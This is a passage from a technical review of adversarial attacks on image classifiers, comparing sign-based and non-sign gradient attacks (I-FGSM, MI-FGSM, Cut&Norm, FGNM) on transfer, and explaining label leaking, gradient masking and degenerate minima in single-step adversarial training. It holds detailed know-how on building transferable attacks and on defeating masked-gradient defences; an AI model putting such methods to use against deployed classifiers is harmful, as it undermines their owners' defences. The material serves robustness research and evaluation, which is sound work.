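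Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, found that running I-FGSM for longer made transfer worse. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 37.1 percent of images with two steps and 15.5 percent with twenty. They attribute the drop to overshooting. Since $\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = g_i/|g_i|$, a sign step of size $\alpha$ is a gradient step in which pixel $i$ has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. That step size grows as the gradient shrinks, when the attack should be taking smaller steps. However, their I-FGSM uses steps of $\epsilon/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so frequent reversals in a long run would leave a small perturbation, which could also explain the result.

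### Momentum and altered images

The momentum attack MI-FGSM, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, showed that an iterated attack does not have to transfer badly. It keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

Dividing by the l1 norm gives every step's gradient the same total weight, and with the usual decay factor of $\mu = 1$, past gradients keep their full weight in later steps. Suppose one pixel's gradient entries over four steps, after this division, are in the ratio 5, −1, −1, 4. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, which returns it to its original value. MI-FGSM uses the signs of the running totals, which are 5, 4, 3 and 7, so it moves the pixel up four times. The size of a gradient entry therefore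 affects MI-FGSM, even though each step uses only a sign.

Long, Tao and colleagues point out in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* that this is close to heavy-ball momentum, a standard way to damp oscillations when training a network. The main differences are the sign and the division by the norm.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* reports a comparison, with ten steps and a budget of 16 levels, in which MI-FGSM transferred much better than I-FGSM. I-FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 29.4 percent of images, while MI-FGSM perturbations fooled it on 55.1 percent. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 every time.

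Altering the image before computing the gradient can help about as much. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step and reached 54.9 percent in the same test. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient with a small kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients from shifted copies of the image. Both methods still take the sign of the resulting gradient.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) gives some evidence of why random resizing helps. It averaged an ordinary surrogate's gradient over random resizes of the same image, which reduced the gradient's length to as little as 0.24 of the original. Much of the gradient was evidently fine detail that changes with each resize and cancels in the average. The averaged gradient agreed better in sign with the gradients of other networks, as the overfitting explanation predicts. With adversarially trained surrogates, resizing made the agreement slightly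 worse in eight of nine pairs, although few of those changes were clearly larger than the sampling error.

### What an unreliable sign costs

Zhang and colleagues argued that momentum helps because the sum of gradients over many steps has more reliable signs than any single gradient. Reliable signs matter because most entries of an image's gradient are close to zero, and taking the sign makes these entries as large as the largest ones, even though their signs are the least reliable.

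They saw two drawbacks in momentum. It makes the perturbation larger on average, and the current gradient has less influence as the accumulated total grows. With a decay factor of 1, for example, the tenth gradient is one of ten equally weighted contributions. They therefore looked for an attack that did not need momentum.

An unreliable sign is not by itself a reason to move a pixel less, however. Let $h_i$ be the target's gradient entry for pixel $i$, which the attacker can only guess from the surrogate. The expected increase in the target's linearised loss is

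$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[h_i].$$

The expected gain is again a sum with one term per pixel, so it is still best to move each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction with the higher expected gain. If the surrogate's sign is right 51 percent of the time, and $|h_i|$ is the same either way, a full move gains $0.02\,\epsilon|h_i|$ on average and a half move gains half as much. Only curvature, visibility, or repeated steps that cancel each other could justify smaller moves.

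### Cut&Norm line by line

Zhang and colleagues replaced the sign in each step of an iterated attack with two operations, which they call Cut&Norm:

1. Start with the perturbation $\delta = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ at $x + \delta$.
3. Find the threshold $t$ below which $p$ percent of the absolute values $|g_i|$ lie.
4. Cut: clip every entry of $g$ to the range from $-t$ to $t$.
5. Norm: divide the result by its mean absolute value, so that the entries have an average absolute size of 1.
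6. Add $\alpha$ times this vector to $\delta$, clip $\delta$ to the budget, and go back to line 2 until the attack has taken $T$ steps.

Take a gradient with five entries, $g = (6, -3, 0.8, -0.15, 0.05)$, and a step size of 1.6 levels, which is a budget of 16 divided by ten steps. The threshold decides how evenly the attack spreads the movement:

| Threshold | Movement of the five pixels, in levels | Average movement | Linearised gain |
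|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80, −2.40, 0.64, −0.12, 0.04 | 1.6 | 36.5 |
| 0.8 (the median) | 2.46, −2.46, 2.46, −0.46, 0.15 | 1.6 | 24.2 |
| 0.05 (the smallest entry) | 1.6, −1.6, 1.6, −1.6, 1.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |

In the last row, every entry has the same absolute value after the cut, so dividing by the mean leaves only the signs. The sign step is therefore Cut&Norm with a very low threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, success generally increased with the threshold and was usually highest with no cut, so their final attack is a raw-gradient step rescaled for each image.

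The rescaling probably matters, since Yang and colleagues' raw PGD used one scale for all images and transferred much worse than signed PGD between ordinary networks.

### The targeted tests

To compare perturbations that have the same l-infinity limit, Zhang and colleagues introduced the average pixel discrepancy (APD), the mean absolute change over all pixel values:

$$\mathrm{APD} = \frac1n\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

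It lies between 0 and $\epsilon$. FGSM's APD is close to $\epsilon$.

They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Each attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, which is much harder to transfer than an arbitrary error. They computed the perturbations on an ensemble of three networks and tested them on a fourth, the hold-out. Each of the four networks was the hold-out in turn. A second set of tests used nine networks, with eight in the ensemble and an adversarially trained one held out. In the table, TI means that the attack also smooths the gradient, and DI means that it also randomly resizes the image.

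| Hold-out networks and attack | Success on the ensemble | Success on the hold-out | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: I-FGSM | 91.2% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| Ordinary: MI-FGSM | 92.0% | 3.5% | 9.8 |
| Ordinary: Zhang and colleagues | 96.2% | 5.0% | 3.8 |
| Ordinary, with TI and DI: MI-FGSM | 76.4% | 22.6% | 10.1 |
| Ordinary, with TI and DI: Zhang and colleagues | 91.5% | 28.5% | 4.0 |
| Adversarially trained, with TI and DI: MI-FGSM | 36.1% | 14.1% | 10.2 |
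| Adversarially trained, with TI and DI: Zhang and colleagues | 73.8% | 37.1% | 4.6 |

Their attack transferred better than MI-FGSM with less than half the average change (APD), so perturbation size can't fully explain transfer. APD is a crude guide to visibility, though, because it doesn't distinguish a few pixels that change by 16 levels from many that change by 4, and the few may be easier to see.

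I-FGSM's APD also supports the claim that the signs are unreliable. If each of the ten steps moved a pixel up or down 1.6 levels with equal probability, the average pixel would end 3.9 levels from its starting value. I-FGSM's average was only 3.2 levels. Clipping at black and white explains some of the difference, but the signs seem to reverse at least as often as they would by chance, and most of the movement cancels.

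### How much of the gain comes from dropping the sign

These experiments compare iterated attacks, so they do not contradict FGSM's optimality for a single step. They show that repeating a rule that is best for one step does not always give the best ten-step attack on an unseen network.

Even in the ten-step comparison, the steps are equal only on average. In the five-pixel example, the attack without a cut moves the first pixel 4.8 levels per step and reaches the budget in four steps, while the sign attack needs all ten. The uncut attack's larger linearised gain comes partly from its bigger steps, since a sign step of 4.8 levels would gain 48. A fairer test would also give I-FGSM a larger step and let clipping enforce the budget.

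The ensemble results suggest that the step size mattered. In the tests with adversarially trained hold-outs, MI-FGSM fooled the ensemble of networks whose gradients it used only 36.1 percent of the time, so ten steps were too few for it. Zhang and colleagues' attack fooled the ensemble 73.8 percent of the time. Dividing hold-out success by ensemble success gives roughly 39 percent for MI-FGSM and 50 percent for their attack. By this rough measure, a large part of the gain on the hold-outs comes from fooling the ensemble more often, and a smaller part from perturbations that transfer better.

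Their claim of a consistent advantage over MI-FGSM also has exceptions. They tested five combinations of input transformations and losses on ordinary networks, and when ResNet-152 was the hold-out, MI-FGSM had the higher success rate in four of the five. With no transformation, the difference was only one image in a thousand (1.5 percent against 1.4), but it was larger with DI (13.1 percent against 9.3) and with TI and DI together (14.1 percent against 11.7). The other three networks all belong to the Inception family, so ResNet-152 was the target least like its surrogates and perhaps the best test of transfer.

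The text also contains an error, giving the improvement with TI and DI as 17.7 to 40.2 percent when the averages in the table are 14.1 and 37.1. The closest match is a different row, which adds another loss function and has averages of 18.5 and 40.1 percent. The improvement is about the same size in each case.

### Why a cosine can't settle the question

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* presents a more mathematical case against the sign. For a small step $\delta$, the increase in the linearised loss is

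$$g\cdot\delta = \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the gradient. For a sign step with $D$ non-zero entries,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2},$$

which is below 1 unless all the entries have the same absolute size. The proposed fast gradient non-sign method (FGNM) removes the angle and keeps the length. It multiplies the gradient by a scale $\zeta$:

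$$\delta' = \alpha\,\zeta\, g, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}{\|g\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The new step has the same l2 length as the sign step, $\alpha\sqrt D$, and a cosine of 1 with the gradient, so it raises the linearised loss by at least as much. This result depends on holding the l2 length fixed, but the attacker's limit is on the largest change to any pixel.

The five-entry gradient shows how the two criteria can disagree. Suppose the attacker takes one step of the full 16 levels. FGNM would move the first pixel by 31.8, which clipping cuts to 16, so the clipped step is roughly $(16, -15.9, 4.2, -0.8, 0.3)$. Its cosine with the gradient is 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the sign step, yet it raises the linearised loss by 147, compared with 160 for the sign step. The sign step is less aligned with the gradient but longer, and the l-infinity limit allows the extra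 length because it caps only the change to each pixel.

The paper acknowledges that clipping complicates the comparison and gives only a qualitative argument that the clipped step remains better. In an iterated attack with small steps, few pixels reach the limit early on, so the attack can still make a longer move on one pixel. The cosine describes those early steps reasonably well, but it can't be used to determine which attack will end with the higher loss or the better transfer.

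A second version, FGNM-K, picks the scale by rank instead. It sorts the values $1/|g_i|$ from largest to smallest and uses the $K$-th. The pixel value at that rank moves by $\alpha$, and every pixel value with a larger gradient entry moves further. For ordinary targets the paper uses $K = 120{,}000$ out of 268,203 pixel values, so in each step more than half of them move further than in the sign attack, unless clipping stops them. The paper chose $K$ from success rates on the target networks, which an attacker with no access to the target could not measure.

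Here is how much the two versions changed the transfer rate to networks other than the surrogate, averaged over four surrogates. "All" means the attack also uses momentum and three input transformations.

| Sign attack replaced | Targets | Change with FGNM | Change with FGNM-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | ordinary | +9.9 points | +18.8 points |
| MI-FGSM | ordinary | −1.2 points | +3.4 points |
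| All | ordinary | −0.6 points | +4.4 points |
| All | adversarially trained | −0.1 points | +1.0 points |

FGNM improves greatly on I-FGSM. When both methods use momentum, however, the version of FGNM that matches the sign step's length does worse than MI-FGSM in 14 of the 16 pairings of surrogate and ordinary target, though it gains 3.3 points on adversarially trained targets. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* attributes the worse results to clipping, because accumulated gradients are large. But the formula divides out the gradients' size, so a more likely reason is that momentum keeps successive steps pointing the same way, and pixels with large gradients soon reach the budget.

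These results also count against Zhang and colleagues' view that an attack without the sign doesn't need momentum. MI-FGSM, which uses both the sign and momentum, beat both versions of FGNM without momentum in all 16 pairings. But these attacks were untargeted and Zhang and colleagues' were targeted, and momentum may matter less when the attacker has to reach one particular label.

### Eight directions and an adjustable scale

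Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* that taking the sign allows too few attack directions. With two pixels, each sign can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine combinations. One changes neither pixel, which leaves eight directions. Four of these require a gradient entry of exactly zero, so in practice the attacker usually has only the other four.

With two pixels, the sign does allow only four diagonal directions, but that count is a poor measure of the attack's strength. For a single step on a linear loss, one of those four is the best possible direction. Over ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, each pixel can finish at any of 11 evenly spaced values, so two pixels have 121 possible endpoints. The iterated sign attack can end near almost any point in the box, but it can't take a direct path there or settle exactly on a maximum between grid points.

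Yuan and colleagues replaced the sign with a fixed multiple of the gradient, or of the accumulated momentum, and clipped the result to the budget. They also trained a small network to set the multiple for each image and step. When trained on only one classifier, the network set the multiple as large as it could, which raised success on that classifier but sharply reduced transfer. To keep the multiple from overfitting to either of two classifiers, they computed the gradient on one and evaluated the result on the other.

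Their theoretical argument for better transfer is weak. It relies on an earlier finding that perturbations transfer better when their pixels interact less, and derives an average interaction of

$$A\gamma^2 + 2B\gamma^3, \qquad B \ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is the scale. They treat the sign as a very large $\gamma$ and conclude that it causes more interaction. But the sign multiplies each pixel's gradient by a different number, the derivation leaves out clipping, and the expression need not increase with $\gamma$ if $A$ is negative. If smaller scales always transferred better, the best attack would hardly change the image, whereas Kurakin and colleagues found that larger perturbations transfer better.

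The experiments are more convincing, because the perturbations were of nearly equal size. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and a single surrogate, replacing the sign in MI-FGSM raised average success on seven other ordinary networks from 85.8 to 89.6 percent, while the average pixel change fell from 5.47 to 5.38 levels. On ImageNet, the same replacement in a translation-invariant attack raised average success from 79.4 to 81.8 percent, while the average change fell from 10.3 to 8.9 levels. Yuan and colleagues tuned the scale on separate validation images, but the tuned settings they list for the sign attacks do not include the step size.

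### Sign and non-sign updates with the same number of steps

Surveys have repeated these findings. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, presents direct gradient scaling as transferring better than sign-based attacks, citing the papers that proposed that method. A benchmark that was not designed around one of the competing attacks is a better test.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks with the same ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images, and budget of 16/255, using ten steps for the iterated attacks. Three of the attacks keep some information about gradient size. I-FGS²M multiplies the sign of each gradient entry by a weight that rises in discrete levels with the entry's size. AI-FGTM applies tanh to the accumulated momentum, which is nearly linear for small values and levels off at ±1 for large ones. SMI-FGRM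 rescales the gradient according to the logarithm of its entries and averages over several nearby points. The averages here exclude the surrogate because nearly every iterated attack fools it.

| Attack | Update | Seven ordinary targets | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | sign, one step | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | sign | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| I-FGS²M | sign with staircase weights | 25.0% | 26.6% |
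| MI-FGSM | sign of momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| AI-FGTM | tanh of momentum | 31.5% | 30.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | sign of momentum, sampled gradients | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | sign of momentum, sampled gradients | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| SMI-FGRM | rescaled gradient, sampled gradients | 54.7% | 43.7% |

FGSM still transfers better than I-FGSM ten years after Kurakin and colleagues' result, although it fooled the surrogate on only 49.2 percent of images, compared with 99.6 percent for I-FGSM. Keeping some information about the relative sizes of the gradient's components improves I-FGSM by 5.4 points on ordinary targets. Adding momentum while keeping the sign, as MI-FGSM does, improves it by 14.7 points. The tanh attack, which combines momentum with size information, does slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

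SMI-FGRM does much better, but it computes several gradients per step, so a fair comparison is with VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, which also sample nearby points. It matches or trails those two on ordinary targets and beats them by about three points on defended ones. Another sampling attack, GRA, also takes the sign and reached 71.7 and 56.6 percent. So at an equal number of steps, dropping the sign beats plain I-FGSM but does not reliably beat stronger sign attacks. Success depends far more on which gradients the attacker combines than on whether the last operation is a sign.

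Two newer methods make this choice less clear-cut. Long and colleagues divide each pixel's gradient by the root-mean-square of that pixel's past gradients. If the root-mean-square covers only the latest gradient, the result is $g_i/\sqrt{g_i^2}$, which is the sign. If it covers more steps, a pixel moves less only when its current gradient is small relative to its past ones, so pixels with consistently small gradients still move as far as the rest.

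Tao and colleagues instead give each pixel a step size that starts at 1, never rises, and falls only if the pixel's momentum entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. But the absolute entries of each normalised gradient add up to 1 over the whole image, so after ten steps at most a handful of pixels could have momentum entries that large. As printed, the algorithm is therefore almost exactly a raw-gradient attack with momentum and an overall step size that the attacker can shrink over time. Both papers report better transfer than MI-FGSM, but each also changes the step schedule, so neither isolates the effect of removing the sign.

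Nearly all of these ImageNet comparisons use a budget of 16/255 and targets with no defences or early ones. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) argues that such tests are misleading and recommends 4/255 and current robust models. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.39 percent of images against an ordinary network and 2.17 percent against one adversarially trained with a method from 2020. Using robust networks as surrogates raised success on robust targets by an average of 6.49 points, more than most of the gains from dropping the sign in attacks that already use momentum.

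## How a model can resist single-step attacks without being robust

A network can classify nearly every FGSM image correctly and still get every image wrong under a slightly longer attack. Wang and Zhang (*Bilateral Adversarial Training*, 2018) trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and another on images made by a single step towards the least likely class. The table compares both with the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD. The budget is 8 levels throughout.

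| Training attack | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

FGSM ranks the only robust network of the three last.

A model that does well under FGSM may be robust, meaning that few images have a perturbation within the budget that fools it. It may instead benefit from label leaking, in which the attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation and the model has learned to infer the label from it. Or the model may have masked gradients, which don't point to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Wang and Zhang's single-step networks seem to have both label leaking and masked gradients, since they do better on FGSM images than on clean ones, and a seven-step attack finds adversarial examples that a single step misses.

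### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking while training Inception v3 networks on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions, using random budgets of up to 16 levels. One network trained on FGSM images and another on single steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label. They then tested each network with the attack it had trained on:

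| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM row can't be a measure of robustness. Robust accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy of 76.6 percent, because the unchanged image is always within the budget. Leaving every image unchanged would have caused more errors than FGSM did. At 8 levels, the attack corrected the network's predictions on at least 12.1 percent of all the images, which is more than half of the network's mistakes.

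Kurakin and colleagues believe the network learns to recognise the perturbation. FGSM applies a simple, predictable transformation that depends on the true label, so the altered image contains information about that label. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image after an attack that uses the true label but misclassifies the same image after an attack that doesn't.

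In Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the FGSM pattern alone identifies the digit, but the model can't use it because the pattern always lowers the model's margin. A deep network can use it because the loss may rise at the start of the step, where the gradient's sign is computed, but fall by the end.

The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterated attack, presumably because its perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper and found that it had leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000. FGSM caused many more errors than that, so nobody had noticed the leak.

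They therefore advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label, and suggested using the model's predicted label instead. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on this version scored 40.0 to 43.2 percent under ordinary FGSM, hardly better than the 36.7 to 40.7 percent of an undefended network. A network trained on ordinary FGSM scored 79.3 to 85.3 percent. Yet the two versions of the attack produce identical perturbations whenever the model's prediction is right. This suggests that much of the ordinary FGSM network's apparent resistance came from using label information in the perturbations, since a perturbation built from the model's prediction contains no new information about the true label.

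### Leaking without true labels in training

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw the same effect in a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on single steps towards the least likely class, and never on FGSM images. Its accuracy was 92.3 percent on clean images and 95.2 percent under FGSM at 16 levels, but 9.2 percent under an iterated attack at 4 levels. Wang and Zhang's second network is another example. Na and colleagues concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and doesn't require the true label.

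Their explanation is that the gradient reverses along the step. In a 20-layer network trained in the same way, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image. For steps of 1 to 3 levels, the average correlation was slightly negative, so moving further in the original direction from there would lower the loss. The average covers only 128 images and the results varied widely, so the reversal probably affected some images much more than others.

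The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Na and colleagues suggest, because their FGSM test still used the true label. Suppose a reversal causes the step to lower the loss. If the attack computes the loss from the true label, the step makes the true class more likely and corrects some of the network's mistakes. If the attack uses the predicted label, the step makes the network more confident in its mistakes. So accuracy can rise above the clean figure generally only if the test attack uses the true label, whichever label the training attack used.

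Some information about the true label may also have entered the training images indirectly, because the least likely class depends on what is in the picture. For example, a network might usually rank the same animal last when given a picture of a truck.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) uses "label leaking" more loosely, for any adversarially trained network whose accuracy is higher under larger perturbations than under smaller ones. By that definition, even Kurakin and colleagues' "no label leaking" network leaks slightly, since its accuracy rises from 72.8 percent at a perturbation of 2 levels to 73.4 percent at 8.

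Avoiding the true label removes the inflated score but doesn't make a network robust. Kurakin and colleagues' main network, trained on single steps towards the least likely class, had 74.5 percent accuracy under one such step of 8 pixel levels. Under repeated small steps towards that class, a network trained in this way had 3.0 percent accuracy, compared with 1.8 percent for an ordinary network.

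### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how a network can pass the single-step test and fail the longer one. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, training minimises the highest loss within the budget. If that loss is close to zero for an image, no allowed attack on the image can succeed. Training on FGSM replaces the highest loss with the loss at a single point:

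$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L_\theta\big(x^{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y\big).$$

The attack computes $x^{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ from the model's own gradient, so changing the weights also changes the point at which training measures the loss. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reach a very low value in two different ways. It can be robust, in which case

$$L_\theta\big(x^{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y\big) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

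Or it can make the linearised loss so misleading that FGSM picks a harmless point while a damaging one exists elsewhere in the box:

$$L_\theta\big(x^{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. The training objective does not distinguish between the two solutions.

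A one-pixel example shows how little the model has to change. Let the budget be 1 and the clean loss 0.20. Very close to the clean input, the loss rises to the right. Further out it falls gently on the right and climbs steeply on the left:

| Change to the pixel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.155 |

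The gradient at the clean input is positive, so FGSM moves to +1 and lowers the loss to 0.155. Moving to −1 would have raised the loss to 2.05, which corresponds to a true-class probability of 13 percent. A small ripple around the clean input is enough to make the gradient there point away from the steep slope on the left. An iterated attack that starts at the clean input and takes very small steps also gets stuck on the ripple, near 0.05.

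The argument proves that such solutions exist, but not that training produces them. A network can also suddenly enter a similar state partway through training.

### Evidence from trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely steps. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after one such step with the loss after a strong iterated attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. One step reached 19 percent of the iterated attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 but only 7 percent on the adversarially trained one. (The paper says the step gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but the comparison makes sense only if 19 percent is the ratio.) The average cosine similarity between the single-step and iterated perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained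 one.

In the adversarially trained network, the gradient was a poor indicator of where the loss was high. Small gradients do not explain the network's resistance to single-step attacks, because its average gradient was longer, at 0.17 compared with 0.10.

The paper also reports that single-step examples computed on such networks are easy to classify "even for undefended models". They are easier than examples computed on ordinary networks, but they still cause many errors. An ordinary Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 19.6 percent of clean images, 30.8 percent of the examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3, and 38.0 percent of those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Na and colleagues found a larger difference with FGSM on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network kept 31.6 percent accuracy on examples from an adversarially trained network and 16.2 percent on examples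 from another undefended one.

However, poor transfer to undefended networks is only weak evidence that an attack is weak. Na and colleagues also transferred iterated perturbations from the same adversarially trained network. The undefended network's accuracy was 60.1 percent under these perturbations, while a second adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 28.5 percent. The perturbations were strong, but mainly against networks trained in the same way.

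Single-step attacks can fool an adversarially trained network less often when the attacker has full access to it than when the attacker uses only other networks' gradients, even though full access should help. Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6 percent of the examples computed from its own gradients and between 35.2 and 36.3 percent of those computed on four other networks. This result contradicted Kurakin and colleagues' expectation that resistance to single-step attacks would carry over to attacks transferred from other models.

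### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading gradients occur only very close to the clean image, an attacker can avoid them by moving away before computing one. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a sign step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big),$$

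where each entry of $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution, so every pixel moves up or down with equal probability. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the two steps together stay within $\epsilon$.

In the one-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the random step goes to −0.5 half of the time and to +0.5 the other half. The gradient points left in both places, so the attack either moves from −0.5 to −1 and succeeds, or moves from +0.5 back to the clean input.

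On a linear loss, the random step does not change the loss on average, so R+FGSM with $\alpha=\epsilon/2$ increases the loss by only half as much as FGSM on average. If R+FGSM is nevertheless much more effective than FGSM, the gradient at the clean image must have been a poor indicator of which perturbations increase the loss.

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues put the same random step before the least-likely step, using a budget of 16/256 and $\alpha=\epsilon/2$. They also tried an attack that takes two gradient steps. These are the error rates:

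| Network | Clean | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step helped against every network, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that a network masks its gradients. But it added 38 points on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and only about 10 on the ordinary one. Starting with a random step also worked better on the adversarially trained version than starting with a gradient step, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that its local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2,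 however, two gradient steps worked better.

They tested R+FGSM itself on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. Every network in the next table was trained on FGSM examples computed with predicted labels, to avoid label leaking. The last column gives the highest error rate from FGSM examples computed on separate, undefended networks.

| Adversarially trained MNIST network | FGSM | R+FGSM | Transferred FGSM, worst case |
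|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B (convolutional, with input dropout) | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C (convolutional) | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D (fully connected) | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Four of the five networks look much more robust under FGSM than under R+FGSM, so preventing label leaking did not prevent gradient masking. One version of B was trained with input dropout, which randomly deletes some pixels during training. The version without it had less than half the error rate under FGSM but nearly four times the error rate under R+FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues think input dropout helps by making the training perturbations more diverse, though it benefited the other architectures only marginally.

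### Why the random step is not a general cure

A network can also learn to resist R+FGSM without becoming robust. When Tramèr and colleagues trained network A on R+FGSM examples, it classified more than 90 percent of them correctly, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 18.0 percent. The random step changes where the attack computes its gradient, but it still relies on one gradient, and training can distort gradients across a wider area.

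Wang and Zhang's results show how many adversarial examples a single step can miss, even from a random start. They used a slightly different attack, which starts at a uniformly random point in the box, takes a sign step of the full budget and clips the result. Against their network trained on least-likely steps, the random start reduced accuracy from 97.9 to 86.2 percent. Seven steps reduced it to zero with or without a random start.

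A random start can also weaken the attack, as it did on Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network. Another network, from Wang and Zhang, kept 46.4 percent accuracy under a seven-step attack, so it had some real robustness. Its accuracy was 55.8 percent under plain FGSM and 63.6 percent under the random-start version. Replacing FGSM with the random-start attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by about a further eight points.

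The training budget seems to affect whether masking appears. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found masking in networks trained on single-step attacks at 16/255 but not in those trained at 8/255. Masking can still occur at the smaller budget, as it did when Wang and Zhang trained at 8/255.

### Masking that comes from the design

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines gradient masking as a defence mechanism that keeps a model from revealing meaningful gradients. But nobody designed the masking in the ImageNet networks above. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that a network learns from masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, and they call the second kind obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose white-box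 robustness was claimed but not proven. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially.

In some designs, the gradient vanishes. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) counts gradients that are too small or too large to be useful for an attack as gradient masking, and notes that masking can be unintentional. A small gradient doesn't hinder FGSM as long as the computer can still determine its sign, which it can't do if rounding turns the gradient into zero.

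Suppose we multiply all of a two-class model's scores by 100. An image whose true class led by 2 now leads by 200, and the other class's probability is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. The multiplication doesn't change the top-ranked class for any input, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. An attacker can get a usable gradient by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two scores as the loss.

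Very deep computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues mention defences that clean up an image with an optimisation loop before classifying it, which amounts to adding many layers to the network. To attack these defences, they search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the attack does not need to differentiate through it.

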